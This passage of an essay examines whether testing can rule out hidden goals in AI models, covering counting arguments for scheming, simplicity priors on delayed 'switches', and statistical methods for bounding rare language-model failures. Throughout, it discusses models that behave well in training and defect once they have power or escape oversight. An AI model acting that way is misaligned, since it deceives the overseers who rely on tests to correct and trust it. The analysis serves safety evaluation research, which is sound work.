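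The fourth step doesn't follow. Suppose someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The number of flips could be one or any larger whole number. The probability that it takes one flip is 1/2, and the infinitely many larger numbers have a combined probability of 1/2. There are also infinitely many numbers above ten, and their combined probability is 1/1,024.

We also can't repair the step by treating all the switching dates as equally probable. Infinitely many equal probabilities add up to zero if each is zero, and to infinity otherwise. So any coherent set of probabilities must make some dates more probable than others, and the number of dates doesn't determine their total probability.

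*Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a question on the forum LessWrong, considers the natural reply that simple rules are more probable than complicated ones. We expect gravity to hold next week partly because a law of gravity that stopped on Tuesday would be needlessly complicated. The questioner doubts that we can reason this way about language models, whose learning algorithms can have complex and unintended consequences as conditions change. This is a fair challenge that a general preference for simplicity doesn't answer. But people can run training many times and see which rules it produces, which they can't do with the laws of physics.

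### The counting argument for scheming

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more careful argument in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). It concerns models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Belrose and Pope quote two versions of the argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), where they argue against it.

In the strict version, a model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward in training. A schemer could have almost any goal that concerns what happens after the stretch of activity that training rewards, since nearly any such goal would give it a reason to earn high reward for now. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward, so other things equal we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith explains this version without endorsing it. He prefers a "hazy" version,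 in which there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves real weight unless we have a reason to think that training avoids it. He admits that this is "not especially principled", but it is a much weaker claim than Arvan's.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar count in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris. In the analogy, God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he shares God's values. Martin Luther follows it because he cares about the text and studies what it requires. Blaise Pascal follows it to avoid going to hell. Hubinger counts essentially one Christ, several Luthers, because there are different ways to be devoted to a text, and a great many Pascals, because a Pascal could have any underlying goal.

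All three behave perfectly in training, so, as Hubinger points out, a developer can't tell from that behaviour which one they have. Which one training produces depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to produce some of the functions that fit the data more often than others. Hubinger argues that deceptive models are the default outcome, but also says that researchers understand inductive bias poorly.

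### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope object that both versions depend on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, the probability of rolling a six on a die is 1/6 if we divide the results into six faces, but 1/2 if we divide them into "six" and "not six".

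With a die we know which division to use. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later forum post, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the harder case, where we don't. If an equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle with its corners on the circle, how probable is it that a random chord of the circle is longer than the triangle's sides?

- If we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3.
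- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, the probability is 1/2.
- If we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

All three methods are "random", so the question has no answer until we know which one someone will use to draw the chord. For AI, the training process corresponds to the method of drawing. Someone who counts possible goals will find few aligned ones, and someone who counts "schemer" and "not a schemer" as the two possibilities will put the chance of a schemer at one half, but neither learns anything about training by counting.

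A commenter on the post replied that almost any sensible way of dividing the space would give friendly goals only a tiny share. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and drew a comparison with evolution. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time, because a selection process can make a rare property common. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the count is from how developers train AI systems.

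Belrose and Pope try to show that the inference fails in a case where we know the answer. A network overfits if it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. Many more functions overfit than generalise, so by the same reasoning training should nearly always produce networks that overfit. They count the functions for a network that researchers trained on 992 problems of adding two whole numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so more than 10^430,000,000 functions get all 992 training problems right. Nearly all of these are variants of "quus" and are useless on the remaining problems, but the real network still learned to solve new problems.

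Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues which shows that networks can represent the bad functions. Goldstein's group trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on a separate set. These networks were nearly perfect on the first set and scored below 53% on the second, where guessing would score 50%. An ordinary training run reached 98.5% on the second set, although the bad networks were close by in the space of possible weights.

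This convincingly refutes the general inference from "more numerous" to "more likely", and it should end the strict argument as an argument about functions. It is much weaker evidence that scheming is improbable. A schemer doesn't overfit, because it answers new problems correctly for the same reason it answered the old ones correctly. We would expect both an aligned model and a schemer to perform well on new problems of a familiar kind, so the likelihood ratio of good performance between them is close to 1.

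Carlsmith gave Belrose and Pope a different reply. He argued that before anyone knew how neural networks generalise, it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability, and that this estimate wasn't foolish just because overfitting turned out not to happen. I think this is a good defence of the hazy argument, as long as we treat its conclusion as a starting point that fairly modest evidence about training could overturn.

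Belrose and Pope also deny that goals are the right things to count. They think a trained network is unlikely to contain a separate slot for a goal, with general machinery that would pursue whatever goal was put there, and that talk of goals just summarises patterns of behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog aims at flies or at little black dots. Where nearly all little black dots are flies, a frog would eat equally well with either aim, so natural selection cannot favour one over the other. Belrose and Pope conclude that there is no precise fact about what the frog aims at, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in situations they are likely to meet.

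They may be right about the frog's aims, but the frog would still swallow a lead pellet if someone flicked one past it. The situations that most worry AI developers, such as a real opportunity to escape oversight, are unlikely to come up in training. How a model would behave in them is an open question, whether or not we describe that behavior in terms of a goal.

### Counting programs instead of functions

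Hubinger replied that he had never meant to count functions and that nobody should. Training produces a setting of the weights, and many settings compute the same function, so a proper count would be of settings of the weights (parameterisations) or of programs.

To see what difference this makes, imagine a computer that reads a string of 100 bits from left to right, runs the program it finds at the start and ignores the rest. We want a program that fits some points that lie on a straight line. Suppose the program for the line takes 20 bits. The other 80 bits can be anything, so 2^80 strings produce the line. Suppose each program that memorises the points and does something arbitrary elsewhere takes 60 bits, and so accounts for 2^40 strings. If there are 2^30 of these memorising programs, or about a billion, together they account for 2^70 strings. Someone who counts functions would therefore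 favour memorising by about a billion to one, while someone who counts strings would favour the line by 1,024 to one.

If every string is equally probable, a program of length L gets a 2^(−L) share of the probability. Extending this to programs of any length gives the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, which favours short programs. Hubinger concludes that a counting argument is sound if done correctly, and that it then implies networks will generalise.

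I agree that this answers the overfitting parody, but it also removes what made the original argument persuasive. Schemers could have many different goals, so there are many kinds of schemer, but this no longer implies that more weight settings produce schemers than produce aligned models. Critics in the same discussion noted that this would be a substantive empirical claim and could easily be false. They also noted that Hubinger seemed to be counting functions when he spoke of a single Christ, because an enormous number of weight settings would implement the same Christ. Hubinger replied that the talk was an informal, high-level presentation.

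### Adding up infinitely many switching dates

With a weight of 2^(−length) for each program, we can check Arvan's fourth step by adding up the weights. Let the aligned program be L bits long, so that its weight is 2^(−L). The variant "be aligned until date T, then stop" contains the whole aligned program, plus c bits to say that there is a switch, plus some number of bits, ℓ(T), to name the date. Its weight is

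2^(−L) × 2^(−c) × 2^(−ℓ(T))

The combined weight of all the variants is the sum of this product over every possible T. The first two factors do not depend on T, so we can take them outside the sum. That leaves the sum of 2^(−ℓ(T)) over all dates, which is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality.

The inequality holds for any code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. The names of the dates need this property, since otherwise the computer couldn't tell where a name ends. To prove it, imagine flipping a fair coin repeatedly and writing down 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The probability that the flips begin with a particular codeword of length ℓ is 2^(−ℓ). They can't begin with two different codewords, because then the shorter one would be the beginning of the longer one. The probabilities therefore belong to events that exclude one another, and such probabilities never add up to more than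 1. It follows that

weight of all the variants together ÷ weight of the aligned program ≤ 2^(−c)

If the switch takes 10 bits to specify, the infinitely many variants together have at most 1/1,024 of the aligned program's weight, and if it takes 20 bits, they have at most about a millionth. The same bound applies when variants differ in what the system does after the switch, or when the switch is triggered by a condition such as "once I have power" instead of a date, because those details also take bits to specify.

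A standard code for whole numbers, the Elias gamma code, shows how the total stays finite. Number the possible switching dates by day:

| Switching date | Bits needed to name each date | Combined weight, as a share of 2^(−L) × 2^(−c) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Days 2 and 3 | 3 | 1/4 |
| Days 4 to 7 | 5 | 1/8 |
| Days 8 to 1,023 | 7 to 19 | just under 1/8 |
| Day 1,024 and all later days | 21 or more | 1/1,024 |

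After 1,023 days of good behaviour, infinitely many dates are still possible, but their combined weight is 1/1,024 of the total weight all the variants had at the start. With a 10-bit switch, the odds of a dated switch fall from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. On this prior, a long record of good behaviour is evidence against a dated switch, though it never rules one out.

Passing tests isn't evidence against every kind of switch. If a system will misbehave once it has real power, tests in which it has no such power don't reduce its weight, however many it passes. This is the careful kind of hidden goal, which passes every test. The combined weight of such variants is at most 2^(−c) times that of the aligned program, so whether the limit is reassuring depends on c. At c = 1, they could have half the weight of the aligned program, which no developer would find acceptable.

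Goodman's problem also applies here, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A programmer could design a language in which every instruction changes its meaning at time T unless the program includes extra bits to prevent this, and in that language the steady program would be longer. A standard theorem limits the difference in program length between any two general-purpose languages to a constant, but that constant can be thousands of bits, far more than any plausible c. Carlsmith likewise treats simplicity, in the sense of code length, as relative to the machine that runs the code.

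So whichever language we choose, the calculation shows that infinitely many alternatives need not be probable. It doesn't show that they are improbable for a trained network. To show that, we would need to know how much a switch lowers a network's probability under training, and nobody chose training's "language" with this question in mind.

### Whether a schemer needs more bits or fewer

I have assumed so far that the misaligned program contains the aligned one and adds a switch. Arvan's functions have that form, but a schemer may not. It could have a short goal and the general ability to work out that good behaviour in training serves that goal. An aligned program has to represent what its developers want, which might take more bits than the schemer's goal. The aligned program would then be longer, and Kraft's inequality would not show that misalignment is unlikely.

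Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, discussed the possible size of this difference in a 2021 forum exchange about safe imitation learning. He compared an intended model with an effective treacherous one, which behaves well until it can get away with misbehaving. If the models were a trillion bits long, he wrote, it would not be that surprising if the intended one were 100 bits longer. Those 100 bits are one ten-billionth of the model's length, but under a 2^(−length) prior they make the treacherous model 2^100 (about 10^30) times as probable as the intended one.

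A hundred independent tests could offset the treacherous model's 100-bit advantage if the model failed each test half the time, but not if it always passed. The difference could just as well be 100 bits in the other direction, and then the tester would have nothing to worry about. Christiano's example shows how sensitive the prior is to tiny differences in program length. Nobody could estimate the lengths of two such programs to within one part in ten billion, so I don't think anyone should be confident about which is shorter.

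Christiano had a reason to suspect that treacherous programs might be shorter than the intended one under the universal prior. Suppose the task is to predict what a camera on Earth will record. The intended program has to describe the laws of physics and then pick out that camera from everything in the universe. A treacherous program could describe a universe in which intelligent beings evolve and try to influence whoever relies on the predictions. Those beings would concentrate on cameras that matter to important decisions, so the program would need fewer bits to pick out the right one. This argument is about an ideal reasoner that considers every possible program, and it is much less clear that it applies to neural networks.

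In a comment on the debate, Belrose wrote that she would be "shocked" if the bias of neural networks toward simple functions had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Hubinger accepted that the universal prior, which favors outputs with shorter programs, is wrong about deep learning in many ways, but he thought more realistic assumptions would mostly leave the conclusion unchanged. Belrose replied that an obviously incorrect formal model is worse than none.

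Belrose and Pope make a related complaint about the word "simple". If it means "short in a language that gives likely hypotheses short names", then anyone who calls schemers simple has already assumed that they are likely. If it refers to the actual bias of training, they think the evidence counts against scheming, for two main reasons:

- Networks have a bias toward functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little. A schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it is no longer in a test.
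- Deep networks act like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to require.

Other participants added that scheming takes extra computation, because the system must keep track of both the truth and its cover story.

I don't find these reasons strong. Language models already change their behaviour a great deal in response to small cues. Adding the words "in French" to a request alters nearly every word of the answer. A model that can do this may need few extra bits to behave differently when nobody seems to be watching. The point about shallow networks is also weaker than it was in early 2024, because many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so their reasoning no longer has to fit into a single pass through the network. The extra computation is a real disadvantage, but a schemer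 would need to think about its cover story only when it differs from the truth.

### What evidence about training would settle it

Both sides in the later exchanges agree that inductive bias matters, and researchers can measure it directly in simple cases. Hubinger describes an experiment in which a network learns to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. During training, "sort by colour" and "sort by shape" are equally accurate. When the researchers then swap the colours, the network consistently sorts by colour, which shows that it learned that rule. Researchers can therefore find out which rule training produces without having to decide which is simpler in the abstract.

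Researchers could estimate how strongly training disfavors a switch in the same way. They would train many networks on data that fit both a steady rule and a rule that changes under some condition absent from the data, then create that condition and count how many networks change their behavior. If one network in a thousand followed the rule with the switch, training would penalize the switch by about ten bits, whatever its length in any programming language. Repeating this with larger models and more complicated rules would show whether the penalty rises or falls. A penalty that stayed high as models improved would support Belrose and Pope, while a low or falling one would support Hubinger.

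How much such experiments reveal about future systems depends on what Hubinger calls path dependence. If path dependence is low, training runs with similar data end up at essentially the same solution, regardless of what happened early on. Mingard and colleagues found some evidence of low path dependence when they compared ordinary training with drawing weights at random until a set fit the data. The two methods produced particular functions with broadly similar probabilities. If that holds for large models, then a count over settings of the weights is roughly the right prior, as Hubinger maintains, and the question is what share of the well-performing settings produce schemers.

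If path dependence is high, the order in which a model learns things can matter more than any count of possibilities. Hubinger cites a study that fine-tuned the language model BERT many times on the same data. Some of the resulting models generalised in nearly the same way, and others very differently. The outcome could then depend on whether a model comes to care about what its developers want before or after it understands training well enough to exploit it. The useful evidence would come from examining models at many points during training. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but took both possibilities seriously.

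Evidence that training favours steady rules over arbitrary switches would also only partly answer the question, because a schemer's switch follows from its goal and its understanding of its situation, and so is not arbitrary. A model that already reasons well about both might need nothing extra to make the switch. The most informative experiments would therefore use models capable of such reasoning, train them repeatedly in settings where scheming and honest work earn the same reward, and count how often scheming emerges when no one has deliberately trained it in.

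That count is harder for hidden goals than for colours and shapes. The researchers could swap the colours and see what the network did. To detect a goal that would affect behaviour only when the system had real power, they would have to build a convincing imitation of that power or find the goal inside the model.

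## Statistical testing: what a run without failures shows

Nobody yet knows how strongly training favours or disfavours hidden goals, so testers would like a result that holds either way. Statistics provides one in the most favourable case, where each test input is drawn independently and at random from the mix of inputs the system will meet in use, and the tester recognises every failure. A run of passes then puts an upper limit on how often the system can plausibly fail. This limit doesn't depend on how many hypotheses fit the results or which of them training makes more likely.

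### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the system fails on a random input. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n passes and no failures can ask how large p could be before such a run became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less, the answer is the p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With a stricter standard of 1%, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6.

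| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence | Clean runs needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that this means software with a failure rate above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on the prior, so it isn't necessarily 95%. A system that never fails is about 20 times as likely to pass all 3,000 tests as one that fails once in a thousand, but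 hardly more likely than one that fails once in a million.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how much people use the system. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A model that failed just under once in a thousand queries would fail almost a million times in a billion.

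The rule also applies only if the system passes every test. If it fails once in n tests, the 95% limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4,700 tests in total to make the same claim. If the developer retrains the model to remove the failure, strictly speaking the count restarts from zero, because the earlier passes came from a different system.

### A billion failure-free hours

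Software engineers encountered this arithmetic long before language models existed. A frequently quoted requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

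They ask what an engineer can conclude after watching a program run for x hours without failing. Suppose failures arrive at random at a constant rate of r per hour, so that the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−rt). Suppose also that the engineer starts with no idea what r is and treats every value as equally plausible. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The chance of x clean hours is e^(−rx). By Bayes' theorem, the engineer's belief about r after the test is proportional to this.
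2. Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours over that belief gives x/(x + t).
3. Setting t equal to x gives 1/2.

After x hours without a failure, the odds of another x hours without one are only even. Even odds of a further 10^9 failure-free hours therefore require 10^9 failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Reaching 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10^-9 per hour takes longer. By the rule of three, it requires 3 × 10^9 failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. With a thousand copies running in parallel, that would still take about 342 years.

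Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about how a program was built. But if engineers start with a more confident prior, the tests add little. In one example, the program is required to have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. The engineer puts that chance at 46% before testing, and 1,000 hours of testing without a failure raises it to 50%.

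Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures from the testing of a command and control system, whose programmers fixed faults as they appeared. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures it was 70 times, so each gain in reliability took proportionally more testing. This is probably because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that could make the program.

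Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published a similar analysis in the same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini cite it as evidence that others shared their concerns. They also correct readers who thought they had set a universal limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, explaining that the reliability that testing can demonstrate depends on how much testing is feasible.

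Engineers can run far more tests than they could in 1993, because they can now run software on simulated hardware. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that once the number of tests is no longer the constraint, other doubts matter more, such as whether the procedure that labels each output correct or incorrect can be trusted. The same doubt applies to tests of language models, where testers often use another model to label the outputs.

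### Probability of perfection

Software's reliability can be expressed as a failure rate or as a "probability of perfection", the probability that the software will never fail because of a fault in it. Littlewood and Strigini regard careful design, code review and mathematical proof as evidence for the probability of perfection rather than for any particular non-zero failure rate, because these methods aim to remove faults altogether.

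The distinction has a large effect over long periods. Suppose a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing. If the engineer knows nothing else about it, the formula above gives a chance of surviving another 10^9 hours of 1,000/(1,000 + 10^9), or about one in a million. Now suppose that evidence from design and proof makes it 90% probable that the program is perfect. A perfect program never fails, so the chance of surviving another 10^9 hours is at least 90%. Clean tests cannot lower that figure, and they raise it if an imperfect program might have failed them.

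The 90% is hard to justify. Suppose a development method has produced a successful product n times out of n. An engineer who began with no opinion about the method should then put the probability that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this still leaves one chance in twelve of a failure. Proofs also leave doubt, because they can contain mistakes and because they apply to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that it could not yet do so for any. By 2011 the tools had improved, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

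This approach suits hidden goals better than it suits ordinary errors. No one expects a language model to be free of mistakes, but a developer who wants to say that a model has no hidden goal is claiming perfection in one respect. The claim is that the goal is absent, not just that it shows itself less than once in a thousand queries. Passing tests is weak evidence that a model lacks a goal that tests would rarely expose, so most of the support for the claim has to come from knowledge of how training works or from the model's internals. Neither yet comes close to proving it.

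### Tests that pass or fail together

Multiplying 1 − p by itself n times assumes that the result of one test doesn't affect the probability of the next. Salako and Zhao examine what happens without this assumption, using a model in which p is still the overall failure rate but a second number, c, is the chance that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. To keep the overall rate at p, the chance of a failure after a pass must be (1 − c)p/(1 − p). The probability of n passes in a row is then

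(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − c)p/(1 − p))^(n − 1)

If c equals p, the tests are independent and this reduces to (1 − p)^n. If c is 1, every test has the same result as the one before, and the probability is just 1 − p, however large n is. Solving for the failure rate at which 3,000 passes would have a 5% chance gives very different limits:

| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Average length of a run of failures | 95% limit on the failure rate after 3,000 passes |
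|---|---|---|
| Same as the failure rate (independent tests) | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 10 | about 1 in 100 |
| 99% | 100 | about 1 in 11 |
| 100% | never ends | 95 in 100 |

In the bottom row, 3,000 tests provide no more information than one. Language model benchmarks can come close to this. Suppose a team writes 30 scenarios and produces 100 rewordings of each. If a model that mishandles a scenario mishandles all its rewordings, the team has 30 independent tests, and the limit is closer to 1 in 10 than 1 in 1,000.

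Testers rarely know how strongly their results are correlated. Salako and Zhao handle this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The method then calculates the lowest confidence that any of the infinitely many priors consistent with those beliefs would give after the tests. Their version also allows for doubt that the tests are independent. If the assessor has no such doubt, the result is the same as in an ordinary Bayesian calculation. Otherwise, the worst case includes systems that fail unacceptably often but whose tests all pass or fail together. They applied the method to a nuclear plant's protection system and concluded that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

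Even a small doubt about whether the tests are independent can matter a great deal when the run is long. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the tests are independent and that the failure rate is between 0 and 1 in 1,000, with every rate in that range equally probable. The assessor gives the other 1% to the possibility that the system fails on one input in ten and its results are perfectly correlated, so it has a 90% chance of passing the whole run. After 1,000 passes, the assessor can still be about 99% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but after a million passes, only about 10% confident. At nearly every failure rate in the assessor's range, a million independent tests would probably produce at least one failure, so the correlated system becomes the better explanation of a clean record.

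This collapse doesn't happen if the assessor starts with some probability that the system never fails. If that probability is half of the 99%, confidence after a million passes is about 98%. So a very long clean record can be reassuring or suspicious, depending on whether the assessor had a good reason, before testing, to think the system might never fail.

### Hidden failures in single prompts

A language model's failures depend on chance, both in which prompt it receives and in which output it produces in reply. A test that samples one output per prompt can estimate the average failure rate well but still give a poor estimate of the failure rate on each individual prompt.

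In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured the difference on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. They sampled five responses to each prompt and then, in a separate run, 150 responses. The model Qwen 2.5 7B gave unsafe responses 7.50% of the time in the small run and 7.54% in the large one. But of the 4,923 prompts with five clean responses, 790 (16.0%) produced at least one failure in the large run. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, 3.8% of such prompts did. This is unsurprising, because by the formula above, five clean responses to a prompt rule out only failure rates higher than 45% for that prompt.

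They then trained a classifier on the small run to predict which of the apparently clean prompts would fail. The 10% of prompts it ranked as riskiest contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. The method assumes that similar prompts fail for similar reasons. That is plausible for ordinary unsafe answers, but a trigger planted on purpose need not resemble anything else that makes the model fail.

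### Extrapolating to deployment

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures among far more queries than they test. They start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour. If that chance is one in a million, the query will almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but the researchers can often calculate it directly from the model's next-word probabilities.

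Jones and colleagues extrapolate from how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10^(−6), and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^(−4). With ten times as many queries, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. They assume that each further tenfold increase shrinks it by the same fraction, to 2.67 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000, which would produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. In practice, they fit a line to the ten highest values in the test set, after transforming the values so that this pattern becomes a straight line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives some reason to expect the pattern.

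To test the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the highest probability that any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 others would elicit the unwanted behaviour. In most of these experiments, that behaviour was producing one specific harmful sentence. Across four models, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the errors must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

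They also studied behaviour closer to what a hidden goal might produce. They wrote 100,000 system prompts (instructions that set up a model for a particular job) and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The average error in forecasting the highest probability of a misaligned answer was 0.05. On questions where no tested system prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The advantage was therefore modest in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model would do in more open-ended situations.

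The method needs fewer samples because it assumes that the rarest failures continue the pattern of the less rare ones. It also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. Jones and colleagues tested it on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. They think it could extend to deployments a million times larger, such as a billion real queries after 1,000 test queries, though checking this directly would be far too expensive.

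### Sampling from an unsafe version

Calculating the probability of one specific sentence takes little compute, but a harmful answer can be worded in many ways. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of any harmful answer to a given query. They gave models 313 plainly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without tricks to get around safety training, and compared each model's most predictable answer with 10,000 random samples. A classifier judged which answers were harmful.

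| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one sample | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some requests yielded a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more samples. The right-hand column calls for some caution because its results depend on the classifier. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such classifiers make mistakes. Broadwater and Broadwater's study used a different classifier, which agreed with a human on only 80% of responses.

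Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They then sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the unsafe version gives some harmful answer with probability 1 in 10, and the original gives it with probability 1 in 100,000, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The average of these weighted counts over all samples estimates the original model's failure rate. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

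Rewording a request could greatly change its failure rate. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 million of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For one of 25 ordinary rewordings of that question, the estimate was 28%. A very low failure rate on one prompt is therefore little evidence that the model will respond safely when a user asks the same thing differently.

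The method needs fewer samples, but it requires the model's weights and an unsafe version that fails in the same ways as the original. If the original has a kind of failure that the unsafe version almost never produces, a sample of 500 will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues build the unsafe version from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, so they must already know what kind of failure they are looking for. A tester who suspects a hidden goal but doesn't know what it is has no such examples. The classifier must also detect the failure, and Angell and colleagues note that a capable misaligned system could cause harm that the classifier misses.

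### Bounds and scores for very rare failures

Both methods produce estimates that could be wrong by an unknown amount. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead proves a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A model's possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path. A program explores the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm. Whenever a judge labels a partial answer harmful, the program adds that branch's probability to a running total. The total can't exceed the true probability, even if the search is badly guided, because missing harmful answers only makes the total lower.

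In one experiment, they asked the model Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of about 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 5.2%. The tree search proved that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million. The true figure could therefore be almost anywhere between 1 in 2.4 million and 1 in 19. (The upper limit is a little looser than the rule of three would make it. A two-sided interval divides the 5% between its two ends, which gives about 3.7/n after a clean run.)

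A lower bound on the failure rate can prove that a model sometimes fails, but it can't show that failures are rare, which a developer must show to call the model safe. The bound also depends on how accurately the judge identifies failures, and the judge in this experiment was a list of forbidden terms. The proof assumes that once a partial answer is harmful, nothing the model adds can make it harmless.

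When failures are too rare to observe, researchers also have to decide what counts as a good estimate of their probability. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000 and a method reports zero, the squared error is only 10^(−10), even though the method missed the risk completely. On a logarithmic scale, the error is infinite. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, designed a score that gives such a method a large but finite penalty. The score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Users can choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

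They tested methods on probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Their own method, a form of multilevel splitting, breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event might become nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, copies them, varies the copies slightly and continues from there. It needs far fewer samples, but it assumes that the model's activations follow a particular bell-shaped distribution with heavy tails.

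With roughly equal penalties for underestimates and overestimates, the new method beat its main rival on two of three models and tied on the other. With a heavy penalty for underestimates, the rival did better because it tends to overestimate risk. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer the rival for that reason.

These experiments tested something much simpler than hidden goals. The models had one to four layers, the inputs were random strings of tokens, and a "failure" meant that a particular token came next. To get the true probabilities, the researchers used about 4.3 billion samples, in which a one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a source of diagnostic evidence, not a way to certify safety.

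### Systems that choose when to fail

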